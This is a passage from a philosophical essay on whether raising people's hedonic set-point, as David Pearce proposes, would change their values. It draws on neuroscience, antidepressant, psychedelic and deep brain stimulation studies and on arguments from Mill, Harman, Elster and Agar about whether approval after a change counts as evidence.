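Some neuroscience supports Pearce. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of having something, from *wanting*, the pull toward it. The two usually go together, but researchers can separate them in animals. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, so its face gives a rough measure of liking. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. These rats stopped seeking food and would have starved next to it, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar on their tongues. Mice with a mutation that gives them extra dopamine pursue sweet food more eagerly but show no more pleasure in it.

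Liking depends more on the brain's opioids, which act in a few small "hedonic hotspots", one of which takes up about a cubic millimeter in the rat's brain. Pearce relies on this division. He associates people's varied preferences with dopamine, and hedonic tone with the mu-opioid system. He would amplify hedonic tone without trying to change people's preferences.

Enjoyment and desire are hard to separate in practice. When researchers stimulate opioid receptors in a rat's hedonic hotspot, the rat enjoys sugar more and also eats more. Animals and people also learn to want what they have enjoyed. A treatment that made company much more pleasant and solitary work slightly more pleasant could leave the mathematician's desires unchanged on the first day. After ten years of enjoying company more, she might have become sociable and stopped doing number theory.

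How people adapt to misfortune suggests that values and mood influence each other. Someone who loses the use of their legs may recover their spirits partly by taking up new interests, so that walking matters less to them. In that case, a change in values helps bring their mood back toward its old level. A person whose mood never fell might not need new interests. A very high set-point could therefore preserve some values that unhappiness would have changed, which is also a departure from the life the person would otherwise have led.

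However, extrapolation concerns a person's considered values, which are not quite the same as either wanting or liking. Wanting in Berridge's sense is an urge, and a man with an addiction can feel it strongly for a drug that he no longer enjoys and wishes he had never tried. We can learn little from experiments on rats about how a change in pleasure would affect his considered view of the drug.

### How a uniform shift can change a choice

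If every experience became more pleasant by the same amount, the better of two experiences would still be better, so a choice between two pleasant afternoons would stay the same. But the change could alter people's choices when one possible outcome has no feeling in it, because that outcome wouldn't improve.

Suppose the mathematician is offered a place on a dangerous climb, and she chooses whichever option gives her the higher expected hedonic tone. Staying at home would give her an average tone of 5. Climbing would give her 8 if she survived, but she has a 10 percent chance of dying on the mountain, which counts as 0. All the numbers are invented.

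| | Stay at home | Climb | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | Climb |
| After adding 80 to every experience | 85 | 0.9 × 88 = 79.2 | Stay at home |

The shift adds 80 to everything she might feel, but it adds nothing to being dead. She now has much more to lose.

Pearce could reply that the woman's values haven't changed, because she followed the same rule both times and the facts were different. That is fair for this woman, who cares only about how she will feel. It is less convincing for someone who climbs because she thinks a life should include some danger, and who finds after the treatment that she can no longer bring herself to go. Either way, an extrapolation based on how much risk people say they would accept would give different results before and after the treatment.

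Pearce's illustrative ranges stretch the hedonic scale as well as raising it. Mapping his present range of −10 to +10 linearly onto +70 to +100 turns a hedonic tone of *x* into 85 + 1.5*x*, so every difference in pleasure grows by half.

Suppose the mathematician has promised to visit her brother on a day when a proof is going well. The day's work would give her a tone of 6, and the visit would give her 2. She also values keeping her promise at 5 points, apart from any pleasure it brings, so the visit scores higher, 7 to 6. After the stretch, the work gives her 94 and the visit gives her 88, plus the same 5 for the promise. The work now scores higher, 94 to 93. The treatment would have to raise the weight of the promise too for her ranking to stay the same. Pearce's idea that pleasure drives meaning suggests that this weight might rise, but not that it would rise by the right amount.

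### Personality under antidepressants

No one has recalibrated a person's hedonic set-point, so the evidence comes from cruder interventions, of which antidepressants are the best studied. Most of the relevant trials measured personality rather than values, and they focused mainly on neuroticism, the tendency to react to stress with strong sadness, anger or anxiety.

In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to take paroxetine, an SSRI antidepressant (120 people), take a placebo (60), or have cognitive therapy (60). They wanted to know whether personality really changes during treatment or only seems to. A depressed person tends to describe himself as gloomy by nature, so his answers to a personality questionnaire might improve with his mood even if his temperament stayed the same.

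The results suggest that paroxetine reduced neuroticism by more than its effect on depression can explain. Patients on placebo improved about 75 percent as much as those on paroxetine on the standard measure of depression, but their neuroticism fell only 23 percent as much. When the researchers adjusted for the improvement in depression, paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did. When they adjusted for the fall in neuroticism instead, the drug's advantage on depression was no longer statistically significant. *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, offers two explanations. The drug may alter personality directly and so lift depression, or it may act on something that underlies both.

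The institute and GlaxoSmithKline, the company that sold paroxetine, helped pay for the trial, according to Penn Today's *Antidepressants May Change Personality, Leading to Reduced Depression, Says Penn Collaboration*. The placebo comparison lasted eight weeks.

In *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016) analyzed the 86 paroxetine patients and 45 placebo patients from the trial who had completed the symptom measures. Paroxetine improved low mood, guilt and worry more than placebo did, but its advantage on bodily symptoms such as fatigue and poor sleep was not significant. After they adjusted for the improvement in psychological symptoms, its advantage on neuroticism was still between 0.50 and 0.68 standard deviations, depending on the symptom scale, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect.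 This strengthens the original finding but doesn't replicate it, because the patients and most of the researchers were the same.

Healthy people provide a cleaner test because they have no depression to recover from. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy people either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. Each had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. The researchers had predicted that neuroticism would fall more on the drug, but found no significant difference. Agreeableness rose slightly, but the change was not significant after correction for the number of traits tested.

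This result does not confirm the prediction, but it is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem. Knorr and colleagues used two questionnaires. On the longer one, neuroticism fell by 3 points with escitalopram and rose by 1 with placebo, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.09). On the other, the placebo group improved very slightly more. A larger trial might have found a modest effect or none. The dose was low, and several participants had little of the drug in their blood. Knorr and colleagues describe an earlier four-week trial in 51 healthy volunteers, in which paroxetine reduced negative feelings and increased sociable behavior.

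Even if SSRIs do reduce neuroticism, this doesn't undermine Pearce's claim, because people low in neuroticism are less easily upset, which is close to what he means by recalibration. These trials suggest that a drug can change a person's emotional make-up, but they don't establish whether the person's values change too. A woman may become calmer and still vote, pray and do number theory exactly as before.

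### Serotonin and the price of harm

Moral judgments are closer to values. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior*, gave healthy volunteers single doses of the SSRI citalopram, a placebo and a comparison drug in separate sessions. The volunteers considered dilemmas in which they could save several people by harming one. After taking citalopram, they were more likely to say the harm was forbidden, but only when the dilemma made it emotionally vivid, as when they would have to push someone to his death. They also refused fewer unfair offers on citalopram in a game where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

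In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked healthy adults how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. People on placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram, the figures were about 60 and 73 pence. Both groups would pay about a quarter more for the stranger than for themselves, so the drug left that preference nearly unchanged, but it raised the amount people would pay to avoid each shock by about two-thirds. As in the invented example of the promise, people valued the same things but traded them off differently.

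The same experiment tested levodopa, a drug the brain turns into dopamine. People who took it no longer paid extra to spare the stranger, so levodopa did affect how they weighed another person against themselves.

The citalopram results don't show that happier people judge differently, though, because single doses of SSRIs generally don't make healthy people happier. Knorr and colleagues note that these drugs do not seem to influence mood in people without depression, so citalopram seems to have changed judgment without changing mood. This raises a practical worry for Pearce's project, because the chemical systems that an engineer would adjust to make people feel better also influence their judgments about what they may do to each other. Adjusting those systems to improve mood could also change moral judgment.

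### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

Psychedelic drugs can produce intense experiences that people describe as revelations, so they are more likely to change beliefs. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies. Afterward, they leaned less toward the view that everything is physical and more toward panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Most of these shifts lasted at least six months. People who were more impressionable beforehand tended to shift more, which suggests that the company and the setting contributed to the shifts. The participants had also chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group.

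The researchers found supporting evidence in a randomized trial that compared psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, with escitalopram in 59 people with depression. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but Do Not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, a later survey by Nayak and colleagues, had more mixed results. People who had taken psilocybin attributed more consciousness to animals, plants and even objects, but they didn't become more or less likely to call themselves believers.

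Personality also changed in the randomized trial. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that neuroticism had fallen in both groups at six weeks, by 0.63 on the researchers' scale with psilocybin and by 0.38 with escitalopram. Openness, which includes curiosity and a readiness to reconsider one's views, rose by 0.23 with psilocybin and by 0.28 with escitalopram. These similar increases make it doubtful that psychedelics have a special power to increase openness, at least in people recovering from depression. No group received only a placebo, so the recovery itself might explain much of the change.

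*Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* describes an earlier, small trial with no comparison group, in patients whose depression other treatments had failed to relieve. Three months later, the patients were less neurotic, more extraverted and more open, and 10 of 30 narrower traits had changed after statistical correction. The patients all knew they had taken psilocybin, and many presumably hoped it would transform them.

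If psychedelics do change beliefs, it is hard to attribute the change to the pleasantness of the experience, because people who take them also see visions, think unusual thoughts and talk to guides who may have views of their own. Raising the hedonic set-point would involve none of these. An advocate can reasonably say that an increase in well-being alone is less likely to change someone's metaphysical beliefs than an experience of apparent union with the universe.

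### A case of natural high spirits, and a case of Johnny Cash

Jo Cameron, the Scottish woman whom Pearce cites as evidence that a very high set-point is possible, has felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life. After a hip replacement at 65, she rated her pain at zero out of ten, apart from a single score of one. She has burned herself and noticed only when she smelled the burning flesh. Geneticists found that she has a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She also has a rare deletion in a neighboring stretch of DNA, now called FAAH-OUT, which normally helps keep FAAH active. As a result, she has more of the chemical in her blood than most people.

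Cameron has strong political opinions and disliked Boris Johnson, which is evidence against the idea that very cheerful people care about nothing. But she has had this genetic make-up since birth, so we have no earlier values to compare with her current ones. We also can't generalize from one woman whose DNA affects pain, anxiety and mood together.

Deep brain stimulation allows the comparison that Cameron's case doesn't, because doctors can switch it off. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man whose doctors treated his severe obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. He had never been much of a music lover. Some months after the treatment began, he heard a Cash song on the radio, and soon he listened to almost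 nothing else. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favorites, and after the doctors restored the current, he returned to Cash.

In this case, a device meant to relieve distress changed one of the things a man was fond of, more than once. The change affected a minor value, and one patient can't show how often such changes occur. Another patient had to choose between the two states he experienced at different levels of current, which raises the separate question of whose preference should count. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) found that ethicists had written a great deal about altered personalities on the basis of very few documented cases. Large changes may be rare, or researchers may seldom have looked for them carefully.

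### Permanent, shared and inherited change

The drug trials lasted weeks or months, and the longer follow-ups covered about a year or less. That is enough time for questionnaire answers to shift, but not for someone to change careers, lose friends or raise children differently. If people gradually learn to want what they enjoy, the effects of a permanent mood change on their values could keep growing long after a trial ends. The effects could also fade as people got used to their new mood.

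The treatments mostly moved unhappy people toward average. In the psilocybin and escitalopram trial, patients began with higher neuroticism and lower conscientiousness than average, and their neuroticism then moved closer to average. Pearce wants to raise people's moods above any level that anyone has experienced. A drug that doesn't harm people's values when their mood is between −5 and +3 might still affect those values at +85, and no current study could detect that effect.

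Changing everyone at once would also make the effects harder to measure. A woman who says she is "more easily upset than most people" is comparing herself with others. If everyone became calmer together, she might give the same answer as before, and a questionnaire would miss the change. The participants in these trials also went home to people who hadn't taken the drug, so if a patient had stopped caring about her brother, her relatives could have told her. If the whole family had changed, they might not notice the difference and might believe she had always been a little distant.

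Germline editing makes a before-and-after comparison impossible, because a girl born with a set-point of +85 would have no earlier values for the edit to preserve. She would learn what matters from her parents, and if they had the edit too, they would teach her about loss without ever having been hurt by one.

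## Whether approval after the change counts in its favour

People who have had a treatment that changes what they value may still be the best judges of whether it was worth having. The widow can only imagine life after her treatment, but her modified self will have experienced life both before and after it. If that self says she is glad she had the treatment, she is giving what we can call post-modification endorsement, the modified self's approval of the change that produced it. The argument for counting her approval has four steps.

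1. The modified self has been in both states, and the original self has been in only one.
2. Someone who knows both states is better placed to compare them.
3. The modified self prefers the new state and would not go back.
4. So the change was probably good for that person.

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861), though he was comparing pleasures, not treatments. He held that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures decidedly prefers one of them, that one is more desirable. He discounted the contrary opinion of a fool or a pig because they have experienced only one of the two.

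Pearce applies the idea to people with much higher set-points. He admits that becoming posthuman isn't "human-friendly", but replies that becoming an adult isn't "toddler-friendly" either, and that neither the adult nor the posthuman would choose to go back. A toddler who hears an adult explain sex won't find it exciting. Pearce thinks superhappiness likewise sounds dull to us because we have never had the experiences we would need to know what we are missing.

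Yudkowsky's comparison between regret after self-modification and Fred's regret over the box suggests a third version. If Fred's later horror at his plan to kill Steve counts against the plan, the widow's later gladness might seem to count against her wish to grieve. Yudkowsky doesn't claim, however, that any change is good if the changed person approves of it.

The two cases differ in what the later self finds out. Fred can open box B and find the diamond there regardless of his mood. When the treated widow looks back on her grief and finds it pointless, she may be seeing something true about grief, or she may only be feeling the effect of the treatment.

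### Knowing both states

Mill's own rule was stricter than the first premise, because it required judges to be equally acquainted with both pleasures and equally capable of enjoying both. He needed the second condition because some people give up intellectual pleasures for idle ones and don't miss them. He replied that these people had lost the capacity for intellectual pleasures before they settled for idle ones, so their preference didn't count. By the same rule, a treatment that removes someone's capacity to value grief disqualifies that person as a judge of grief.

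After the change, the widow could still describe the sleepless nights and repeat the reasons she gave the doctor, but she might remember those reasons only as things she used to say. Even ordinary feelings are hard to recover once they pass. After a large lunch, it is difficult to take seriously how hungry we were an hour earlier.

People can sometimes still understand a state of mind after leaving it. A woman who has been depressed and recovered several times knows both conditions well, and people who leave a religion can often still explain its appeal. One could test a person whose feelings have been changed by asking her to make the case for her old view, then asking people who still hold it whether she has understood them. If a widow's grief had been removed, and widows who still grieve recognized themselves in her account, her preference for the new state would deserve more weight.

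Pearce predicts that our descendants would find today's best experiences boring, if they recalled them at all. That makes this argument harder for him to use, because people who never think about the old state aren't comparing it with anything.

His toddler comparison has another weakness. We think adults know better because they understand more, not just because they like being adults. They can predict what will upset a toddler, while a toddler can't do the same for them, and they can usually explain why the toddler was wrong about the electrical socket. A higher set-point doesn't by itself bring that kind of understanding. Someone can also be unwilling to go back without having made progress. A retired surgeon with dementia may be happier in his care home than he ever was at work and have no wish to return to his old life.

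The third premise can also fail. A person may refuse to go back because of a craving, without thinking the new state is better. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* warns that someone who keeps stimulating a part of the brain involved in reward is not necessarily expressing their values. It describes a hypothetical patient who validly consents to stimulation, welcomes the change in her desires, and asks for more. When the stimulation stops and its effects wear off, she is horrified by what happened to her and withdraws her consent.

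Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, discuss why asking this patient to reflect more carefully might not help. Some theories hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Critics answer that we would first need to know whether the reflection was her own. If we consider only what the patient values while the current is on, we rely on the values in doubt. Pugh and colleagues would look instead at values that have lasted and that fit with her other values and rational beliefs, and they encourage patients to reflect with the stimulation both on and off. The widow's treatment cannot be switched on and off, and her wish to grieve fits well with her other values before the treatment.

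### What approval is evidence of

Even if the modified self is sincere, well informed and able to remember, her approval may be no evidence of whether the change was good for her.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why. Let "good" mean that the change was good for the person, and "bad" that it was not. Then

*P(good | approval) / P(bad | approval) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(approval | good) / P(approval | bad)]*.

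The left side gives the odds that the change was good, given that the person now approves of it. These equal the odds before hearing from her, multiplied by the probability that she would approve if the change was good divided by the probability that she would approve if it was bad. If approval was equally likely either way, this ratio is 1 and her approval doesn't change the odds.

In the table below, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the probabilities are invented.

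| | Chance of approval if good | Chance of approval if bad | Ratio | Odds after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back operation | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Widow's treatment | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A patient's approval of a back operation is evidence that it worked, because if it had failed he would still be in pain and able to complain. The widow's treatment removes her objection whether or not the objection was sound, so she would be glad in either case and her approval is not evidence that the treatment was right. Asking a thousand treated widows wouldn't help, because the same is true of each of them.

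A complaint could be very informative, though. Suppose that 99 percent of people approve if the treatment is good for them and 97 percent approve if it is bad. One person's approval raises the odds that the treatment is good by only about 2 percent. But 1 percent complain if it is good and 3 percent if it is bad, so one complaint divides those odds by three. It would take about 54 independent approvals to cancel it out. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to have a similar asymmetry. It should require strong evidence before acting on a recommendation from distant future selves that present people can't understand, but give serious weight to those selves' warnings of regret. His reason was that distant extrapolations are unreliable, which is a separate worry from treatments producing their own approval.

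The calculation leaves the odds as they were, so it doesn't show that the treatment is bad. Someone who already had good reason to think grief is harmful can keep that opinion. The modified self may also say more than "I'm glad." If she says she sleeps through the night and is as close to her sons as ever, we can check her sleep and ask her sons. These reports are evidence in a way that her general approval is not, because they could turn out to be false.

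We also need to estimate how likely people would be to approve of a bad treatment. Knowing how the treatment works helps, because people can be disappointed by a drug that relieves pain without changing their opinions, but probably not by one that makes them think well of drugs. Researchers could also look for treated people who had done badly by standards they held beforehand, such as those who had lost friends they used to care about. If these people approved as often as other treated people, approval would be a poor guide to whether the treatment was good.

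### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have shifted to fit a person's circumstances. He was criticizing utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people have stopped wanting whatever they couldn't get, he argued, a society can score well while offering them very little.

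Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from two other changes that he found less troubling. One is learning, as when someone tries living in the country and discovers that she likes it. The other is what he called character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without its noticing, through a process that has nothing to do with how the grapes taste.

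The widow's new opinion of grief would arise in a similar way. She would stop valuing grief just when she could no longer feel it, and no argument about grief would have played a part. If she had wanted to lose both her grief and her wish to grieve, the treatment would have been a form of character planning. But she refused it, so if she were treated anyway, as her twin was by mistake, her contentment would be closer to the fox's.

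A defender of the treatment can reply that adapting is often reasonable. A man of sixty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer isn't deceiving himself, and he would be worse off if he still wanted it badly. Calling a preference adaptive can also be condescending. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized writers for applying the term to deaf people who prefer their lives to hearing ones. People in an unusual situation may have found something good in it that outsiders miss.

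The origin of a preference doesn't show that the preference is mistaken. The fox's grapes may really have been sour, but the fox's opinion is no evidence that they were. Similarly, anyone defending the widow's treatment needs a reason to think it good that doesn't depend on her having come to like it.

### Being glad either way

Elster criticises how the later preference came about. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) makes a criticism that applies even when the later preference is reasonable.

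People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad to have done. Harman's example is choosing to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she will be glad of it the next day. This reasoning appears to depend on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something in the future, and that you won't be in a worse position to judge it then, you should prefer it now.

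A matching principle for beliefs is plausible. If I know that tomorrow, with better information, I will reasonably believe a bridge is unsafe, I should stay off it today, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth will be the same tomorrow. But Harman argues that a person's reasonable preferences can change without new information, because they depend partly on whom the person loves.

Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby and knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait. That gladness will be reasonable, because it would be strange for a mother to wish her child away because her own education had suffered. Yet the girl should wait, because her life will go much better if she does, and she doesn't yet love a child who would give her a reason to think otherwise. Harman's other main example, parents who decline a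 cochlear implant for a deaf baby, is more controversial. She uses it to argue that people can reasonably prefer something that is worse in every way they should care about. The argument relies on her view that the benefits of being deaf don't outweigh what is lost.

The girl will be glad whichever she chooses. If she waits, she may have a son called Tommy in her twenties and be thankful that she didn't have a different child at fourteen. If she reasoned from her future gladness, she would conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she shouldn't. Harman also denies that her being glad either way makes both choices acceptable, because having a baby at fourteen would still be unreasonable. The widow likewise can't assume that both options are acceptable just because she would endorse whichever state she ended up in.

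The widow also can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her *more* glad. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the fifth child, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. She would be more glad after the worse choice, because love is more intense than prudence. In the invented scores for the widow, her modified self gives the treatment a 9, while her original self gives staying as she is only a 6. Mary's case is a reason not to conclude from these scores that the treatment is the better choice.

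Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a good reason to think one should do something. It was a good reason in the case of the paper, where she would be glad she had spent the evening working because that really was the better choice. The inference becomes unreliable if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The treated widow may well be unable to identify with a woman who wanted to go on grieving, so her gladness could be reasonable without giving her original self any reason to accept the treatment.

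None of this counts against following one's predictions when they all favor the same choice, as they do for Fred with his boxes and for the depressed man who wants to be well. Harman doesn't endorse a general rule even for these cases, and she leaves open whether some aversions could reasonably make people regret having made the best choice.

The same difficulty affects advice from other people. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can learn from what parents tell her. She considers the objection that parents may be unreliable because they treat being glad that their children exist as a sign that having children was the better choice. Someone who asked recalibrated people whether to be recalibrated too would have to allow for a similar mistake.

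### Welcoming the body snatchers

Harman's mother gains someone to love, but the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses an example in which people lose the ability to love. In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over sleeping people's minds and bodies. The resulting pod people are calm, feel no love or ambition, and are eager for others to join them. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) argues that we shouldn't welcome being snatched even if we are convinced that we will have very positive experiences afterward.

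Agar had used the film earlier, in his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, to explain what he calls transformative change. McBain (2014) reports in a review that such a change alters people's mental or physical characteristics in a way that both causes and justifies a significant shift in how they evaluate many of their own experiences, beliefs or achievements. Because the change can justify the shift, Agar doesn't need to say that the pod people are confused. They may be right to be satisfied, given what they have become, even if the humans are also right to flee.

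Agar applies the idea to people who would raise human abilities far beyond their present range. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he writes that many of the things that matter most to us depend on our having roughly human capacities. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings. A future in which we had outgrown them might please its inhabitants, but it would be worth less to us now.

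The choice in the film is easy, however, because it is doubtful that the original people survive at all, and their replacements have lost nearly everything the audience values. Pearce's recalibrated widow would still love her friends and miss her husband, even if missing him never felt bad. The film counts against the general claim that people should welcome any change they will later be glad of, but it doesn't show that recalibration resembles being snatched. Anyone who thinks the two are alike would have to say what recalibrated people would lose.

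This argument may also count against ordinary growing up. A nine-year-old boy might reasonably be appalled to learn that he will soon lose interest in his model trains and spend his evenings worrying about girls. Agar accepts some moderate enhancements and rejects radical ones, though according to a review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, he acknowledges some vagueness between the two. He would have to count the boy's change as moderate to avoid objecting to it.

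### When approval is part of the benefit

The discussion so far has treated approval as evidence that a change was good. On some theories, approval is part of what makes the change good. If a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, a treatment that gives them new wants and satisfies those wants has benefited them. The Bayesian objection then does not apply, because there is no separate fact about their welfare for their approval to be evidence of.

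The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a case that tests this view. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly replace all his desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as desires for casual sex, mindless work and television. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a post about the case, describes a more respectable new life, in which Arneson leaves everyone he loves and spends his days happily reading about science. He has no false beliefs about his situation, and over his lifetime he is better off by every general measure of subjective well-being, including how fully he gets what he wants.

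If more well-being of this kind is always better for a person, Arneson should take the pill. The post grants that he might want to if he cares more about his own happiness than about Sam and the rest. But it argues that if he would rather keep his attachments, the pill would be worse for him, no matter how pleased he was afterward. It quotes John Rawls, who objected that such theories treat people as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty that prevents greater satisfaction.

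The post allows that people can be wrong about what is best for them. They may have false beliefs, discount their own future unfairly, or neglect some of their present feelings. In each case they overlook attitudes that they already have or will have. The attitudes the pill produces, however, would exist only because of the pill. If nobody gives it to Arneson, he won't become a science reader who is disappointed to have gone without it.

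A theory also needs a way to weigh competing desires other than by the satisfaction that results. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World* describes Faith, who can either become an astronaut or become a pilot and take a pill that makes her want to be a pilot. If the two careers would satisfy her equally well, a theory that only adds up satisfaction gives her no reason to prefer either. A theory could avoid this result by identifying a person's good with what they would want *now* if they foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences. This approach extrapolates from the original self, and it supports the widow's refusal.

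The reply to Arneson's case is that we create new wants in people all the time and think we have done them good. Parents who pay for piano lessons hope to give a child a love of music she doesn't yet have, and they don't regard her later enjoyment as worthless because they caused it. One could say that the lessons only brought out the child's existing disposition to enjoy music. But the treated widow was in some sense disposed to enjoy life without grief, too. The loss of Sam and everything else he loved seems to be what is wrong in Arneson's case, so a pill that added an interest in science and took nothing away would be much harder to refuse.

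### The original self's attachment to its own state

These objections are all about the modified self, but her defender can point out that the original self's preference also has causes. Grief makes people want to hold on to grief, and nobody chose the temperament they now wish to protect. Pearce makes this point about human psychology in general, which evolution shaped to spread our ancestors' genes, largely regardless of whether they enjoyed their lives. A woman born with a set-point of +85 would presumably refuse to have it lowered to ours as firmly as the widow refuses to give up her grief.

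If the widow would refuse the treatment whether or not her grief was worth keeping, her refusal also leaves the odds unchanged. She would then reliably favour her current state both before and after treatment, so neither her refusal nor her later approval would be evidence of which state is better.

The symmetry is imperfect because the treatment, as described, guarantees approval, while grief doesn't guarantee refusal. Grieving people disagree about grief, and many would take a pill for it. The widow could have answered otherwise, so we might learn something about her grief from her answer, or we might learn only that she is stubborn or that her church approves of mourning.

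The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that the original self sees grief clearly and the modified self doesn't. But it doesn't support the treatment, because showing that the original self's judgment is unreliable doesn't show that the modified self's is reliable. The original self may also have a claim that doesn't depend on being a good judge, since it is her mind that the doctor proposes to alter.

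### A patient who chose the ward

Doctors in the Netherlands once had to decide in which state to consult a patient. In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain, he entered the hospital in a manic state caused by stimulation from the electrodes. He was chaotic and megalomaniac and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer didn't help.

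When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms grew so much worse that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

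After a thorough ethical evaluation, the team judged that with the stimulation off he was competent to decide about his treatment. They asked him in that state, and he chose stimulation and admission to a psychiatric ward. He was legally committed, as he wished, to a chronic ward in the regional psychiatric hospital.

The doctors asked the man to decide while he was lucid, rather than relying on his approval of being manic, and he agreed to give up his clear mind. He was unusually well placed to judge, since he had recently lived in both states and had his insight back when he compared them. But his choice doesn't show that he preferred mania. The alternative was lying in bed with severe symptoms, and he may have accepted the mania so that he could walk. We also can't tell how much his misery at that moment influenced him.

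Richter (2026) notes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that Felicitas Kraemer explains the patient's decision in terms of authenticity, or being true to himself, while Walter Glannon treats the case as one about autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative, partly because Kraemer's conclusions rest on a single patient.

In a later article, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) write that a change in a patient's sense of who he is need not be a problem in itself. Almost everyone has to revise their sense of who they are at some point, for instance after being divorced or widowed. They think the important question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. For the widow's treatment the answer is predictable,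 because she would find the change liberating once it had happened.

They also say that a doctor should follow a competent patient's wishes even when they conflict with the doctor's advice. In the Parkinson's case, competence was enough to decide whom to ask because the man was competent in only one of his two states. But the widow is competent now and would still be competent after the treatment.

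## Which changes of feeling an extrapolation may include

The widow's doctor can't use competence to decide which version of her to consult, and so has to ask whether the treatment itself is the kind of change that an extrapolation may include.

An extrapolation has to include some changes of feeling, because learning produces them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes wanting to see a man hanged and then losing that desire on learning that he is the defense attorney, not the accused. Nobody would call the news an interference with the mind, though most people would say that of a surgeon removing the same desire with an electrode. An extrapolation therefore needs a test that includes changes of feeling produced by learning and excludes those produced by directly altering the brain.

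Three invented people can show how well a test does this. Martin is severely depressed and says that nothing is worth doing. He takes an antidepressant because his sister insists, and two months later he wants to garden again. Colin tries heroin out of curiosity, becomes addicted, and now thinks that taking it was the best idea he ever had. Ruth has never eaten pineapple and has no wish to. Someone gives her a slice, she loves it, and she starts buying pineapples. Her case comes from Sobel (2009), who points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that pineapple might benefit a person who doesn't currently want any.

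Most people would let an extrapolation include Martin's recovery and Ruth's discovery but not Colin's addiction. A good test should give the same answers without anyone first having to decide which of the new desires are good. There are five main candidates.

1. *Information:* the change works by giving the person information.
2. *Content:* the process would not have worked equally well for any other content.
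3. *Prior wish:* the person wanted the change beforehand.
4. *Higher-order fit:* the resulting desires fit the person's higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.
5. *History:* the person would not reject the resulting desires on learning how they arose.

The table shows whether each test would let an extrapolation include the change.

| Test | Martin's recovery | Colin's addiction | Ruth's pineapple |
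|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No | No | Disputed |
| Content | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
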